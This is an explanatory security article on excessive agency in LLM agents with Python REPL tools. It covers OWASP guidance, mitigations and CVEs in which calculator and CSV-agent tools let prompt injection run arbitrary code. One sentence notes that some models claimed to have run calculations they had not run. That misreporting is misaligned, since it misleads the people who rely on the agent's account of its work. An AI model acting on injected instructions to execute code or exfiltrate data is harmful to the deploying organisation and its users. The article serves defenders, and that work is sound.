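# Excessive agency and insecure tool design in LLM agents with a Python REPL and web lookup tools

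## An agent with search, a calculator and a Python shell

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next. Each action is a call to a tool, a function that the program runs when the model outputs a request for it. Many agents have a web search, a calculator and a Python REPL (read–evaluate–print loop), which runs any Python code the model sends and returns whatever the code prints.

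Developers mostly add the Python REPL so that the agent does arithmetic correctly. But Python is a general-purpose language, so the same tool can also delete files. The security organisation OWASP calls this weakness excessive agency and ranks it third in its 2026 list of risks to LLM applications, as SC Media reported in *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

### The agent loop

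A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a web page or run a program, so the agent program does these things on its behalf. Anthropic, in *How tool use works*, calls the arrangement a contract: the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model determines when to call them. One question goes through the loop like this:

1. The program sends the model the user's question together with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a short description in ordinary English and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts.
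2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured piece of text with the name of a tool and an input for it.
3. If there is a call, the program runs the matching function and collects the output.
4. The program sends the conversation back to the model with the output added at the end.
5. The model again produces an answer or a call. The cycle stops when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

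OpenAI's *Function calling* describes nearly the same steps and adds that the tool definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, while results usually come back as plain strings. The model therefore receives the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's question and the contents of a web page as one long sequence of text. It never receives the code behind each tool. Anthropic states explicitly that Claude receives only the schema and the result, so a tool could do much more than its description suggests, and the model would have only the outputs as evidence.

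The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between written thoughts and actions and receives an observation from the outside world after each action. LangChain, a software library for building agents, still describes its agents this way on the *Agents* page of its current documentation. The original question-answering experiments gave the model access only to Wikipedia. It could fetch the first five sentences of an article, find the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, or finish with an answer.

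Even so, looking things up helped. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of failures by hand on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia passages. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without looking anything up, and for none when it used the ReAct loop. (The loop had its own problem: in 23% of its failures, the search had returned nothing useful.)

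### A harmless question

In this example, a company runs a research assistant on one of its own servers to answer employees' typed questions. The agent has four tools: `search`, `fetch_page`, `calculator` and `python_repl`. The developer has not given it an email tool, a file tool or a connection to any database.

An employee asks how much the revenue of Norrvik Instruments, a fictional supplier, grew between 2020 and 2024, both in total and per year.

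| Round | Tool and input | Text that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search`: Norrvik Instruments annual revenue 2020 2024 | Titles, addresses and short extracts for several pages, including the company's annual reports for both years |
| 2 | `fetch_page`: the address of the 2020 report | The text of the report, which gives revenue of €250 million |
| 3 | `fetch_page`: the address of the 2024 report | The text of the report, which gives revenue of €400 million |
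| 4 | `calculator`: `(400 - 250) / 250 * 100` | `60` |
| 5 | `python_repl`: `print(round(((400 / 250) ** (1 / 4) - 1) * 100, 2))` | `12.47` |

In the sixth round, the model makes no tool call and outputs the answer that revenue grew by 60% in total, or about 12.5% a year. The yearly figure is the rate r for which 250 × (1 + r)⁴ = 400, and the Python line solves for r by taking a fourth root.

The model chose each of these steps. It searched first because a company's revenue can change. Under a similar rule from Anthropic, Claude searches for information about specific organisations that might have changed, and answers questions about mathematics and established facts directly. The model chose Python for the last step, although any calculator that accepts powers would have given the same number.

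Tutorials teach this combination. For example, the training company KodeKloud walks developers through an agent that searches the web for the date of a tournament's first match and then uses a Python REPL to count the days until then.

### What the model knows about its tools

The historical source for the set is an early documentation page, LangChain's *Tools*, which lists the ready-made tools that a developer could load by name. These are the descriptions of the three main ones, without the instructions about input format that follow some of them:

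| Tool name | Description |
|---|---|
| Search | "A search engine. Useful for when you need to answer questions about current events." |
| Calculator | "Useful for when you need to answer questions about math." |
| Python REPL | "A Python shell. Use this to execute python commands." |

Page fetching was there too, under the name "Requests", with the description "A portal to the internet."

LangChain divided each entry into a description, which the program passes to the model, and notes, which it does not. The notes for the Python REPL read "Maintains state." A variable set in one call is still there in the next, but the model would have to discover this by trying. The description also omits which machine runs the code and under whose account. The model is not told the tool's authority, meaning everything it can read, change or contact.

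The descriptions also don't make clear which tool fits a growth-rate question, since "Calculator" covers questions about maths and "Python REPL" covers Python commands for any purpose.

The wording has hardly changed since. The sample code in LangChain's *Python REPL integration*, the current page for the tool, gives the model the same two sentences and a reminder to print the output. On that page, LangChain also warns developers that it no longer maintains the package containing the tool, and that the tool can execute arbitrary code on the host machine. The description given to the model does not include the warning about arbitrary code.

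Newer systems also use the same three tools. The research system in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) gives each tool to a separate agent. One runs Python, one uses a calculator built on the mathematics library SymPy, and one searches the web through Google or Brave.

### Why developers add the REPL

LangChain's stated reason for the Python shell is that for complex calculations it can be better to have the model write code than write the answer directly. The evidence for this comes from *PAL* ("program-aided language models"), in which Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) observed that models were good at working out the steps of a word problem but unreliable at carrying them out. They therefore had the model write the steps as a short Python program and ran it in an ordinary Python interpreter.

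On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, writing programs instead of reasoning in prose raised the score of OpenAI's Codex model from 65.6% to 72.0%. Gao and colleagues then made the arithmetic harder without changing the steps, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. On this version, Codex scored 23.1% when it reasoned in prose and 61.2% when it wrote programs. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the large numbers confused the model about what to do. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers, so most of these failures came from the arithmetic.

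Models have improved much since 2022, but the leading models of 2025 still struggled with long arithmetic without tools. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and at 20 digits most models already made a noticeable share of errors. In most of the mistakes, the model either lined up the digits wrongly or slipped on a carry in a borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. The carrying errors seemed largely independent of each other. If a model errs on each borderline column with probability p, it gets a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At an illustrative error rate of 2%, the chance of a correct sum with twenty borderline columns would be about 67%.

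Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could execute code, because it usually wrote a short script to do the addition. The interpreter calculates exactly, but the model still got some sums wrong, either because it skipped the tool or because it miscopied the result.

Two later results agree with this. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any reasoning, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones that way. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compares models trained to solve word problems in prose with models trained to solve them in Python. As the number of operations in a problem rises from two to six, accuracy in prose drops from 69% to 11%, while accuracy in Python stays at or above 86%.

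Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a good counterexample in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They gave models 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science and had them either write code or answer directly. For models that can program competently, the two methods scored within about three percentage points of each other. These models mostly failed by choosing the wrong method for the physical situation, which an interpreter doesn't fix. Code did help with long derivations, which sometimes exceeded the output limit in prose, and with problems that need repeated approximation, where models answering directly often stopped after one round. It also left a record that a person could check. Ran and colleagues had seen models claim to have run calculations they had not run, although in their own tests this was rare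 and only smaller models did it.

Arithmetic is now a fairly weak reason to give a strong model a REPL when the calculation is short, like the one about Norrvik, but a much stronger reason when the computation is long or iterative.

Developers have found other uses for generated code. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its web search tool so that Claude writes and runs code to filter search results before reading them. The new version does this by default. Anthropic reports in *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) that the change raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. In its sample request, which is close to the Norrvik question, the user asks Claude to look up two share prices and then calculate which company has the better price-to-earnings ratio. The code runs on Anthropic's servers,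 not the customer's. The developer Simon Willison (2026) took the feature as further evidence that code execution is the "ultimate swiss army knife" for models that work with data.

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced the usual tools of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with a single tool that runs Python and shell commands and keeps its state between calls. On both computation tasks and repairs to existing software, success rates stayed within three percentage points of those with the full set of tools. A coding agent needs a tool like this for its ordinary work, whereas the research assistant used its REPL for one line of arithmetic.

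General-purpose tools are also becoming more common across agents. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that change something outside the agent, as opposed to reading or analysing, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools, mainly those that operate a computer or a browser, and also classes tools that execute arbitrary code as general-purpose. Downloads are only a proxy for use, since an agent may never call a downloaded tool.

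### Some security terms

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone gets a model to follow instructions that its user and developer never gave it. In the indirect form, the attacker places the instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page. Stein notes that an agent with access to the open web is more likely to encounter such instructions.

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the authority its current task needs. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry for *least privilege*, applies the rule to users and to processes acting on a user's behalf, a description that fits an agent.

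A sandbox is an environment that limits what running code can reach, but people use the word loosely. The University of Virginia's list of agent tools for teaching, updated in February 2026, describes LangChain's Python REPL as "sandboxed", but LangChain warns that the code runs on the host machine.

Remote code execution (RCE) is an outsider's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine. When researchers disclose a software vulnerability, including one that allows RCE, it normally gets a CVE, a public identifier made up of a year and a number. Many CVEs also have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, which owns the standard, said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that the score reflects a flaw's technical severity. NIST lists scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 and above as critical in the two most recent versions of CVSS.

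## How security guidance defines the problem

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers. All three editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications (2023, 2025 and 2026) have an entry on excessive agency. The 2023 edition also had an entry on badly designed tools, which fits a Python REPL more closely than the excessive agency entry does.

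### From two entries to one

OWASP's 2023 entry on insecure plugin design, *LLM07*, dealt with the input that plugins, its term for tools, accept. Plugins often took free text from the model without checking it, and an attacker could exploit this, in the worst case to run code on the machine. The listed flaws included taking all parameters in a single text field and accepting raw SQL or programming statements in place of parameters. A Python REPL has both properties by design, because its one input is a program.

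The main remedy was to give each plugin separate inputs with fixed types and ranges. For the Norrvik question, that would mean a growth-rate tool that accepts only two revenues and a number of years.

OWASP's *LLM08* entry, on excessive agency, in the same edition covered the actions a model can trigger through its plugins. The two entries overlapped because a plugin that accepts any code also permits almost any action.

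The 2025 edition has no plugin entry. The last remedy under excessive agency, now numbered LLM06, repeats the old advice on secure coding standards and automated security testing. The new edition omits the advice on typed parameters and the example about raw programming statements. The nearest equivalent is a warning against open-ended tools.

OWASP's description of excessive agency changed little between 2023 and 2025. OWASP replaced "plugin" with "extension" and added other agents as a possible source of bad instructions. It also narrowed the human approval requirement from all actions to high-impact ones. In both versions of the example attack, a malicious email manipulates an assistant meant only to summarise a mailbox. The assistant sends spam in the 2023 version. In the more serious 2025 version, it searches the mailbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker.

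In August 2026 excessive agency became LLM03, again with much the same content. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a Japanese IT company's comparison of the editions, finds no special additions to the entry and concludes that a foreseen risk has now appeared in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the same three causes as before.

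### Three root causes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the weakness as what enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, regardless of why the model malfunctioned. The cause might be an attacker's web page, or a vague question and a weak model. Whether an assistant deletes a folder by mistake or on an outsider's instructions, the weakness is its ability to delete the folder.

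Excessive functionality means that an agent's tools can do more than the task needs. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them. The research assistant is a more extreme case, because the employee's question needs a fourth root and the REPL can run any Python code. OWASP also includes tools that a developer tried and replaced but left available to the agent. A REPL could easily be left alongside the calculator that replaced it.

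A tool has excessive permissions when it has more access to the systems behind it than its task requires. A tool meant only to read a database might log in with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. A tool that serves one user at a time might connect through a privileged account that can open everybody's files. The research assistant could have the same fault if the agent program runs under one server account, because code written to answer a junior employee's question could then open any file that account can open.

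Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go ahead without an independent check, as when a tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. Users would not want to approve every growth-rate calculation, but the agent program receives a calculation and a file deletion as calls to the same tool, with only the code inside differing. A rule like "ask before deleting" is therefore hard to attach to `python_repl`, though it would be simple to attach to a tool called `delete_file`.

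In the mailbox example, OWASP proposes a fix for each cause, any one of which would have stopped the theft. The tool could be limited to reading mail, its login could have read-only access, or a user could review every message and press "send".

The three causes are harder to separate in a REPL. A mail tool has a fixed set of functions, so a developer can remove "send" and leave "read". A REPL's functions are whatever Python can do with the permissions of the account that runs it, so restricting those permissions is also the main way to limit its functionality.

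### Excessive agency or improper output handling?

OWASP separates excessive agency from improper output handling, which is the failure to check and clean a model's output before passing it to other software. The REPL looks like a clear example of improper output handling, since the agent program executes text from a model. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a close reading of the new edition on a Taiwanese technology site, lists remote code execution among the consequences of improper output handling.

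The remedies don't work well for a REPL, though. Eric reports that OWASP tells developers to re-encode output for its destination and to use parameterised queries, which send a database the command and the data separately so that it never runs the data as a command. Both methods work when the developer expects data, such as a customer's name, but a REPL is meant to receive programs. Encoding a program so that it can't run would break the tool, so the only check left is to judge whether each program is safe to run.

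A calculator that passes its input to Python would be a better example of improper output handling than the REPL. Its developer meant to accept only arithmetic but forgot to reject everything else, and a check that allows only numbers and operators would fix it. The REPL runs code as its developer intended. The mistake was giving it to an assistant that needed a calculator, which is better described as "excessive agency". A REPL that runs unchecked code with broad permissions arguably has both weaknesses, but better checking of the model's output would not fix the excessive agency, which is the larger problem.

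The 2026 document also has a diagram that groups the ten risks by their part in an attack. As Eric describes it, the outer ring holds entry points, the middle ring holds amplifiers and the centre holds the final harm. Excessive agency and improper output handling are amplifiers. They don't usually start an attack, but they can make a successful prompt injection cause a dangerous action instead of just a wrong answer. Excessive agency can also be an entry point, for instance when an attacker has already compromised one of the tools.

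### OWASP's remedies

OWASP lists eight measures that it says can prevent excessive agency. The right-hand column applies each to the research assistant.

| Preventive measure | For the research assistant |
|---|---|
| Minimise the number of tools | Remove `python_repl` if the calculator is enough |
| Minimise the functions of each tool | Let `fetch_page` read pages but not submit forms |
| Avoid open-ended tools | Replace `python_repl` with a tool for growth rates |
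| Minimise permissions | Run the tools under an account that cannot open unrelated company files |
| Run tools in the user's context | Give each call only the access of the employee who asked |
| Require user approval | Ask a person before any high-impact action |
| Complete mediation | Have the systems behind the tools check every request, and not leave the decision to the model |
| Sanitise inputs and outputs | Check the text that enters and leaves the model, and test the tools' own code |

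OWASP states that two further measures will not prevent excessive agency but can limit the damage. The first is logging and monitoring what the tools and the systems behind them do. The second is rate limiting, which caps the number of actions in a given period and so gives people more time to notice that something is wrong. Rate limiting suits a mail tool, where one call sends one message, but it does much less for a REPL, because a single call can contain a loop that repeats an action thousands of times.

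OWASP advises avoiding open-ended tools "where possible" and gives two examples, running a shell command and fetching a URL. The research assistant has both kinds, since `python_repl` is at least as general as a shell and `fetch_page` accepts any address. `python_repl` would be easier to give up, because the assistant had to read two annual reports to answer the question but never needed a general-purpose language. In OWASP's example, an application has to write to a file. A shell tool could do this but could also execute any other command, so OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files.

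Google's Android Developers guidance, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, similarly recommends strictly limiting the tools and Android permissions available to a model, giving each tool a narrow function, and requiring human approval for every high-impact operation.

"Prevent" overstates what some of the eight measures do. OWASP itself describes minimal permissions as a way to limit the scope of undesirable actions, and an agent with minimal permissions can still be fooled. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database company Liquibase, told the security company ReversingLabs that every mitigation on the 2026 list is about limiting damage after an attack has succeeded. His view is compatible with OWASP's wording if "prevent" refers to the excess authority, which a developer can remove in advance, and not to the manipulation of the model.

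Sandboxing is not among the eight measures, and the 2025 entry only links to an NVIDIA article about it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the 2026 edition, OWASP recommends sandboxes to restrict a model's access to networks and internal services, but does so under unbounded consumption, the entry on runaway use of computing resources. A developer who wants to keep a REPL and reads only the excessive agency entry could miss one of the most relevant measures for code execution.

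Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the 2026 document at length, gives its general advice as "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, has turned this advice into four measures. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, summarises them as read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and everything downstream, and human approval for whatever is hard to reverse. Constantin also notes that Wilson is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam and should be read with both roles in mind.

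Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with much of this. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs enough agency to repair its own security gaps, and that cutting its agency makes it both less capable and less secure. An agent also generates its behaviour afresh on each run, so nobody can review that behaviour in advance as they would ordinary software. Maccherone instead proposes fast feedback that detects a failure, finds its cause and lets the system adapt.

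The point about unpredictable behaviour is a good objection to approval steps and to filters that try to recognise bad code, but a weaker one to limits on authority, which work without prediction. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth made this argument in the same article, saying that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. Self-repair may be useful in large systems, but an assistant that answers questions about suppliers has nothing to repair with a Python shell. Feedback also comes too late if the first failure sends a confidential file to a stranger.

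### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

OWASP based the earlier editions on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team then built classifiers to sort the records into categories. About 86% of the records (6,639) had enough detail to classify.

A vote among practitioners still accounts for three-quarters of the ranking, and incident data accounts for the rest. The project leaders said they gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data could wrongly override it. The incident data can move an entry by a tier when it differs greatly from the vote.

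The practitioner vote and the incident count differed widely on two risks. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. Misinformation, meaning false output that people or programs then act on, ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident count. It rose from ninth place to seventh.

The published weights don't fully explain the result. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh among the incidents would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and would rank below an entry that came second in both, which would score 2. Yet prompt injection stayed first and sensitive information disclosure second, although Invicti describes the vote and the data as fully in agreement on disclosure. OWASP presumably weighted something more detailed than ranks,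 such as the size of each entry's lead in the vote.

Accounts also differ on how well the evidence supports the rise of excessive agency. In OWASP's (2026) press release for the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the record agree most clearly. Invicti says the same in one part of its article but elsewhere names sensitive information disclosure as the only entry with full agreement. It also calls excessive agency's move from sixth to third the biggest climb on the list, although unbounded consumption rose four places, from tenth to sixth.

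The entry's rise is still informative because its content hardly changed, so a new definition can't explain it. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, also speaking to ReversingLabs, attributes the rise to changes in deployment. He says most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, and that agents with memory, tools and file permissions had become the norm by 2026. Practitioners seem to treat excessive authority as a current problem, and the incident record seems to support this, which is a reasonable ground for checking it early in a security review.

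The ranking cannot show how likely a particular agent is to cause harm, because the list counts incidents but not the agents in use. If the number of agents grew tenfold and incidents fivefold, excessive agency would look worse on the list even though there would be half as many incidents per agent. The ranking also does not distinguish harm involving Python shells from harm involving mail or database tools, or measure how well any remedy works.

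Incident counts are hard to interpret. OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean attacks reach the public databases. This is plausible, but the counts alone cannot confirm it, and the same reasoning could excuse a low count for any risk that experts already fear. The totals also depend on how the classifiers treat incidents that involve more than one risk. For example, when a malicious web page gets an agent to delete files, the incident involves both prompt injection and excessive agency.

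Ranks are also relative. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the last on the list, even though its scope grew. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the entries above it had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". Its listed consequences still include remote code execution.

### Guidance written for agents

OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers models used as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools to call, memory between sessions and effects on other systems. OWASP considers neither list complete alone, and the 2026 entry on excessive agency refers readers to the agentic list.

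The research assistant counts as agentic because its model chooses which tools to call. The agentic list has separate entries for tool misuse and unexpected code execution. This distinction is useful for the assistant because a model can misuse a tool without running any code, for example by fetching an address it has no reason to visit. Code execution deserves separate attention because one Python call can do the work of many tools.

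Vendors have begun to turn the list into instructions for developers. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* starts with over-privileged tools and says that most developers give agents broad access when they need only a fraction of it. One example is an email summariser that can also delete and send mail, similar to the one OWASP has used since 2023.

All of this guidance is voluntary, and CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* stresses that neither list is a compliance framework. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does impose legal duties, but on a different part of the problem, vulnerability reporting. Constantin reports that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team about an actively exploited vulnerability and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Penalties go up to €15 million or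 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

The Act governs products, not how companies deploy agents. The maker of an agent product would have to report an actively exploited flaw in it. But a REPL that runs whatever code it receives is working as designed, and the company that deploys a research assistant decides whether to connect the REPL to it.

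## What the Python tool lets the agent do

LangChain's Python REPL runs the model's code inside the agent program, so the code can open any file the program can, read the program's stored keys and use its network connection. Several tools whose names don't suggest that they run code, including calculators and assistants for spreadsheet data, have worked the same way, and public vulnerability databases list some of them.

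### From the model to the interpreter

In the Norrvik example, the model's last tool call was one line of Python that printed 12.47. An older build of LangChain's source code shows the route such a line takes:

1. The agent program hands the line to the tool as a plain string of text.
2. A function named `sanitize_input` removes spaces and backticks from both ends, and the word "python" from the start.
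3. The REPL writes a warning to the program's log that it can execute arbitrary code. It does this only on the first call.
4. Python's built-in `exec` function runs the string as a program.
5. The tool collects whatever the program printed, or the error message if it failed, and the agent program passes that text to the model.

The `sanitize_input` function strips the backticks that models often put around code so that the code will run. Despite its name, it doesn't check whether the code is safe, so a line that deletes a folder would pass through unchanged.

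In LangChain's REPL, `exec` runs in the agent's own process unless the developer sets a time limit, which the ready-made tool doesn't do. With a time limit, the REPL runs the code in a second process and stops it when the time runs out. This keeps an endless loop from freezing the agent, but it isn't a sandbox, because the second process has the same user account, settings and network connection as the first. The second process's variables also disappear when it ends, so the REPL no longer keeps state between calls.

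LangChain has a second version of the tool, `PythonAstREPLTool`, which turns the code into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the program. The tool uses the tree only to separate the last statement from the others, so that it can return that statement's value without a `print`. It does not search the tree for dangerous operations, as some security software does.

### What the code inherits

An operating system bases a program's permissions mainly on the account that started it. It does not distinguish between code the developer wrote and code a model generated.

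| Inherited from the agent program | What model-written code can do with it on the research assistant's server |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, change or delete anything the server account can, possibly including the agent's own source code and logs |
| Environment variables | Read the settings that the program received when it started, which often include keys for paid services |
| Network access | Contact outside addresses, and any internal system that accepts connections from this server |
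| User identity | Act as the server account, so that other systems see the assistant and not the employee who asked |
| Memory and state | Use variables from earlier calls, and reach objects that the agent program holds in memory |

The research assistant can use the email, file and database modules in Python's standard library, even though the developer never gave it an email tool, a file tool or a database connection. Code in the REPL could delete files straight away, and it could send mail or query a database if a mail server or database accepts connections from the server running the REPL.

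The environment variables are probably the easiest row to overlook. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) report in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* that most apps of this kind keep their OpenAI API key there. Anyone who has the key can use the model at the owner's expense. So even on a server with no confidential files, code run in the REPL can usually read at least one secret.

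State can also carry information from one employee to another. If the agent program creates a single REPL at startup and uses it for everybody, a variable set while answering one employee's question is still there when another employee asks the next.

Cloudera's *Secure Tool Execution and Development* describes the same arrangement in a commercial product. Agent Studio, Cloudera's software for building agents, used to run its own tools and its customers' tools in one shared environment, with access to paths on the host machine and inherited environment variables. Cloudera acknowledges that this could expose credentials and leak data, and now offers isolated environments for customers' tools. *Reduce risk with configurable filesystem isolation for tools* (2026) announces a smaller change to Agno, another agent framework. Since January 2026, Agno's Python tool has by default read and written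 files only within one base directory. The announced limit applies only to files, so it does not change the other rows of the table.

The tool's short description, which begins "A Python shell", is accurate whether the REPL runs on a locked-down machine with no network or on a server full of customer records. The developer can therefore change what the tool lets the agent do without changing the description. This can also happen by accident, for example when a colleague later stores a database password on the same server.

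### Calculators that ran Python

LangChain described its early calculator to the model as useful for maths questions. The calculator used a component named LLMMathChain, which had a model turn the question into Python and then ran the code. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, reports in the flaw's official record, *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), that prompt injection could make LLMMathChain execute arbitrary code through `exec` in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same versions in its own *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

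The calculator therefore gave the agent much the same authority as the Python REPL. A developer in early 2023 who removed `python_repl` from the research assistant but kept this calculator would not have reduced what an attacker could do.

Another LangChain maths feature had the same weakness. It was based on PAL, a method in which a model writes the steps for solving a word problem as a program. *CVE-2023-38896 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, records that the function `from_math_prompt` allowed arbitrary code execution in LangChain versions up to 0.0.194.

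Griptape, another Python framework for agents, had a similar flaw in its calculator. Liu and colleagues list it as CVE-2024-25835 and attribute it to executing code without checking it. *Remote Code Execution (RCE) Affecting griptape package* (2023), from the security company Snyk, confirms that versions before 0.18.0 used `exec` unsafely and credits Tong Liu, the study's first author, with the discovery. Snyk lists no CVE for the flaw, so the CVE number is less well supported than the flaw itself.

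According to its source code, Griptape's *CalculatorTool* now evaluates its input with numexpr, a library for numerical expressions. The tool's description offers "simple numerical or algebraic calculations in Python", and its input instructions ask the model for a single line without imports, but the tool still accepts any string. Numexpr limits what that string can do, because it handles a much smaller language than Python. Even a narrow evaluator can be vulnerable, though. The vulnerability database GCVE (2023) lists arbitrary code execution in LangChain 0.0.245 through numexpr's `evaluate` function as CVE-2023-39631.

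Composio, a third framework, had a `mathematical_calculator` that passed its input to Python's `eval`, according to OpenCVE's *Unsafe eval usage in composiohq/composio* (2025). Unlike `exec`, which accepts a whole program, `eval` accepts only a single expression. This restriction gives little protection because an expression can still call functions.

The Composio flaw scores only 7.2, although its potential damage is rated as high as that of the LangChain calculator flaw, because the attacker already needs high privileges. In CVSS version 3, the base score for flaws like these is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal. With high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the impact part is 5.873. Exploitability is 3.887 if the attacker needs no account and 1.235 if the attacker needs high privileges, so the sums are 9.760 and 7.108, which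 round up to 9.8 and 7.2. The scores therefore partly depend on who can reach the tool. An internal assistant that only logged-in employees can use is harder for a stranger to address directly than the public app assumed in a score of 9.8.

To determine whether a tool is open-ended, a developer has to find the function that finally receives the model's string, because the tool's name is not enough. In several of these calculators, that function was `exec` or `eval`.

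### Data-frame and CSV agents

LangChain also offered agents that answer questions about tables, stored either as CSV files (plain text with comma-separated values) or as data frames (tables held in memory by Python's pandas library). When the user asks a question such as "which region had the highest sales?", the model writes pandas code to answer it and `PythonAstREPLTool` runs the code, though to the user the agent looks like a search box for a spreadsheet.

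INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39659* (2023) records that a remote attacker could execute arbitrary code through this component in LangChain versions up to 0.0.232, and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39659* (2023), a later revision of the same entry, extends the affected range to every version before 0.0.325. INCIBE's range probably stops at 0.0.232 because Liu and colleagues, who take credit for the discovery, examined that version. Version 0.0.300 would therefore have seemed safe to a company that checked only INCIBE's entry.

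Like the REPL itself, the component works as designed, so it is debatable whether this is a vulnerability. But a developer who chose an agent to query a CSV file and has not read the source code has no particular reason to expect that it can open other files on the server.

LangChain has since moved the REPL from the main `langchain` package, where the older build imported it from, to `langchain_experimental`, which the current sample on LangChain's documentation page uses. Developers now have to install a second package, which makes accidental use less likely but doesn't reduce the tool's authority. LangChain also no longer maintains the experimental package, so new flaws in it may not be fixed.

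The data-frame and CSV agents also have a setting named `allow_dangerous_code`, which a developer must switch on before the agents can use the Python tool. This is a fairly good form of consent because the name warns the developer of the danger. But it only works if the person who gives consent is the person who will run the agent.

Langflow lets people build agents by connecting ready-made blocks, one of which was a CSV agent. NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* (2026) records that Langflow hardcoded `allow_dangerous_code=True` in this block, which automatically gave the agent LangChain's Python REPL. An attacker could use prompt injection to run Python and operating-system commands on the server. The official CVE record, MITRE's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (2026), gives the vulnerability a severity score of 9.8. Langflow fixed it in version 1.8.0.

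LangChain had asked for a deliberate decision about whether to allow this behaviour, but Langflow allowed it for everyone who used the block. Those users had no option to turn it off, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-376* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. OSV recommends switching the setting off by default or removing it, and adding a visible switch if some users need the feature.

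The flaw may well attract attackers. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts the probability that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. On 4 November 2026, its estimate for this flaw was 35%, higher than for about 98% of scored vulnerabilities (GCVE, 2026). The estimate for the numexpr flaw in June was under 2%.

### The LLMSmith study

Liu and colleagues found many of these flaws with LLMSmith, a system they presented at the computer security conference ACM CCS in 2024. Their paper was the first systematic study of remote code execution in frameworks for LLM apps. It is now mainly of historical interest because most of the software it covered dates from 2023.

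LLMSmith searches a framework's source code for calls to dangerous functions such as `exec` and `eval`. It then traces each call back through its callers until it reaches a function that an app developer would use directly. The result is a call chain, such as the one from LangChain's data-frame agent down to `exec`. The researchers checked each chain by hand.

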